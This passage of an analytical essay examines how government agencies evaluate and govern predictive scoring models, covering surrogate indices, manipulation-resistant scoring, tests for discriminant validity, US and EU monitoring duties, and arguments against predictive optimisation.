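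Some outcomes take years to arrive, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and colleagues, 2019) combines several early outcomes into a forecast of a later one. An analyst uses older data that contain both to estimate E[*Y* | *S*], the average long-term outcome *Y* for people with early outcomes *S*. In a new trial, the analyst calculates this forecast for everyone as soon as the early outcomes are known. The difference in the average forecast between treated and untreated people is the estimated long-term effect.

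The researchers tested this on a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller. Under the JTPA, an index that included enrolment in education could have counted trainees' further study as progress.

The method assumes that the programme affects the long-term outcome only through early outcomes, and that these predict it in the new setting as they did in the old data. A new selection rule or reward can make the second assumption false. In an invented example, 70 per cent of people with a job after six months also have one after five years, compared with 30 per cent of those without a job at six months. If training raises six-month employment by 20 percentage points, the index predicts a gain of 0.2 × 40 = 8 percentage points in employment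 after five years.

Now suppose the agency starts to fund centres according to six-month employment, and the centres place the extra 20 per cent in temporary jobs, after which only 40 per cent of them are in work at five years. The true gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, but the index still predicts 8. To notice this, the agency has to follow at least a random share of trainees for the full five years, so it still needs long-term records even though the index gives a first answer sooner.

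### Scores that allow for manipulation

Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections for manipulation require an agency to know how hard each kind of manipulation is. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimated this in a field experiment in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that imitated digital lenders, which score applicants by how they use their phones. They paid participants to change particular behaviours and used the responses to estimate how hard each one was to change. They then built scoring rules that allowed for these responses, and paid participants according to the results. When participants knew the formula, these rules predicted better than standard ones.

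Manipulation does most damage when some people are better at it than others. Suppose a characteristic *x* has a variance of 1 and raises the outcome one for one. If the agency publishes a weight *b*, each person inflates *x* by *bg*, where *g* also has a variance of 1 but is unrelated to *x*. After the agency corrects for the average inflation, the avoidable squared error is

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴

With the usual weight of 1, the error is 1, the same as if the agency had ignored *x*. The best weight, about 0.59, reduces the error to 0.29. If the agency instead retrained on each manipulated cohort until the weight settled, the weight would end at 0.68 and the error at 0.32. In this example, measuring how hard manipulation is for applicants reduces the error only slightly more than repeated retraining does, though retraining would expose applicants to several different formulas before the weight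 settled.

An agency also has to pay for the experiment, and its results can go out of date as people find new ways to game the score. The experiment measured how individuals respond to modest payments, which may not predict how Colombian officials would behave before an election. Some of the characteristics that are hardest to fake, such as a past stay in the county jail, are also impossible to change. A score that relies on them is difficult to game but gives the people scored no way to improve it.

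### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

A score can resist manipulation and still track something it should not, such as poverty or poor language skills. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for this. The analyst names one or more outcomes the score should predict and one it should not. For each outcome, they fit a curve that converts the score into a probability, then measure how wrong that probability is for each person. The score passes only if there is clear evidence that it predicts the unwanted outcome less well. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, perhaps because the sample is too small.

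Coston tried the test on a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of four outcomes for 46 per cent of students and the best-predicted for 2 per cent. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent. A version trained to hide race did not pass either.

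The figure of 91 per cent is less informative than it looks, because 93 per cent of the students in the data are white. Even a useless score that was the same for everyone would predict race better than first-year grades for those 93 per cent. The fitted curve would give each student a 93 per cent chance of being white and a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades. On the usual logarithmic measure, the error for a white student would be −ln 0.93 = 0.07 for race and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for grades.

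Coston's concern gets better support from a measure that does not depend on how common each outcome is. The model ranked a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white student 89 per cent of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63 per cent of the time. An agency using the test would do well to choose outcomes that are about equally common, or to compare each error with the error from guessing the average.

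Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score for defendants' risk of reoffending. The test did not show that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. The same comparison for race narrowly missed the threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 when the test required 0.025. Coston stresses that even passing the test would not make re-arrest a good measure of crime. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail.

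A welfare office could use the same approach to check whether its fraud score predicts deliberate concealment better than honest mistakes, but only if investigators had recorded the difference. Coston notes that the UK's welfare department used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud.

### Legal duties to monitor

In April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must document an impact assessment that covers a system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects, and must safely stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices. The memorandum also calls for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It applies only to federal agencies, not to a county's child-protection score.

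The deadline passed in April 2026. The IRS had adopted its own policy that February, but managers said in July that they had received no implementation guidance from the Treasury. The agency has agreed to complete its outstanding assessments by November. Monitoring also needs staff, and FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026) reports that the IRS's research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI full- or part-time.

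An assessment could lead an agency to ask whether its model has the right objective, because the agency has to state the system's purpose and expected benefit. But the memorandum does not specifically require the agency to test whether the predicted quantity serves the policy goal. An agency could write that a model's purpose is to find tax returns with errors, show that it finds them accurately, and never consider whether the legislature cared more about large-scale evasion.

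The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes somewhat closer to requiring a check of the objective. It classifies systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires their developers to test accuracy and monitor performance. Developers must also state what they assume their data measure, and address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If a developer stated that past investigations measure fraud, an inspector could challenge that assumption, although the Act does not prescribe a test of it.

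These duties may not apply to many tax models, because the Act's preamble says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The duties are also not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as benefit decisions.

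### The argument for not using such models

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues (2023) question whether agencies should use many of these systems at all. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, then examined eight consequential systems, including COMPAS.

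Wang and colleagues make seven objections. Three concern the model: the recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters, the training data may not match the people the system is used on, and many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. The other four concern its use. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, people may adapt to the system, those it harms may have no practical way to contest the result, and technical adjustments may not remove unequal performance between groups. The researchers found that the objections applied to all eight systems they examined and that developers could not easily design around them. They conclude that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it.

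The cost of the remedies strengthens this argument. Agencies often adopt a model to save money, but random reserves, trials, long-term follow-up and appeals all need staff. An agency that paid for all of them might save little, but without them it would not know whether its model worked.

The objection about the limits on predicting people's futures is weaker for tax audits, because an error on last year's return already exists and an examiner can check it. The other objections can still apply.

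Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, study a problem that would remain even if predictions were perfect, which arises when an agency with too few places serves people in strict order of priority. Suppose a city has 1,000 homeless people, half from the north and half from the south (the figures are invented). Its ranking puts 100 people, 80 of them northerners, in the top category. With 550 places, the city can house everyone in the top category and half of the rest, so 58 per cent of northerners and 52 per cent of southerners get a place. With only 50, it houses 8 per cent of northerners and 2 per cent of southerners.

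The gap is 6 percentage points in both cases, but northerners' chances rise from 1.1 times to four times those of southerners. With a finer ranking in which only northerners reach the very top, the ratio can grow without limit as places run out. Moon and Guha argue that people may therefore see a system as increasingly unequal when budgets shrink, even if its rules stay the same.

They compare this with giving each category a fixed share of the places. If the city reserved 40 per cent of its 50 places for the top category, it would house 6 per cent of northerners and 4 per cent of southerners, but only 20 of the 100 people in greatest need instead of 50. A city that considers the ranking accurate might reasonably accept the larger ratio.

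### What would take the model's place

Critics of predictive optimisation have to say how agencies should choose instead, because caseworkers and older rules also follow proxies. GAO found that some risk scores in the IRS's Dependent Database varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. Moon and Guha's result would also hold for a caseworker working down a handwritten list. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson and colleagues suggest that a formal system may be easier to correct than habit and intuition, because outsiders can examine why it made a decision if the agency is open about how the system works.

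This reply shows that removing a model does not remove the proxy, but it does not show that the model is better than what it replaced. Caseworkers in Amsterdam did at least as well as the model, and screeners in Allegheny County produced a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. Before adopting a model, an agency can make the same comparison by having staff and the model assess the same cases.

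A lottery is the only one of these alternatives that uses no proxy to choose among cases, and how well it works varies widely. In Henderson and colleagues' tax experiment, random selection found less than a third as much tax as ranking by predicted amount and led to more audits of compliant people. But in the student-aid trial, choosing students at random did more good than choosing those least likely to apply.

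An agency could also spend the money on screening more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare this with improving the model by dividing the gain from more screening by the gain from better prediction. In the earlier example of an agency looking for the worst-off fifth of a population, the ratio is about 2.5, so doubling the screening is the better choice unless it costs more than 2.5 times as much as improving the model.
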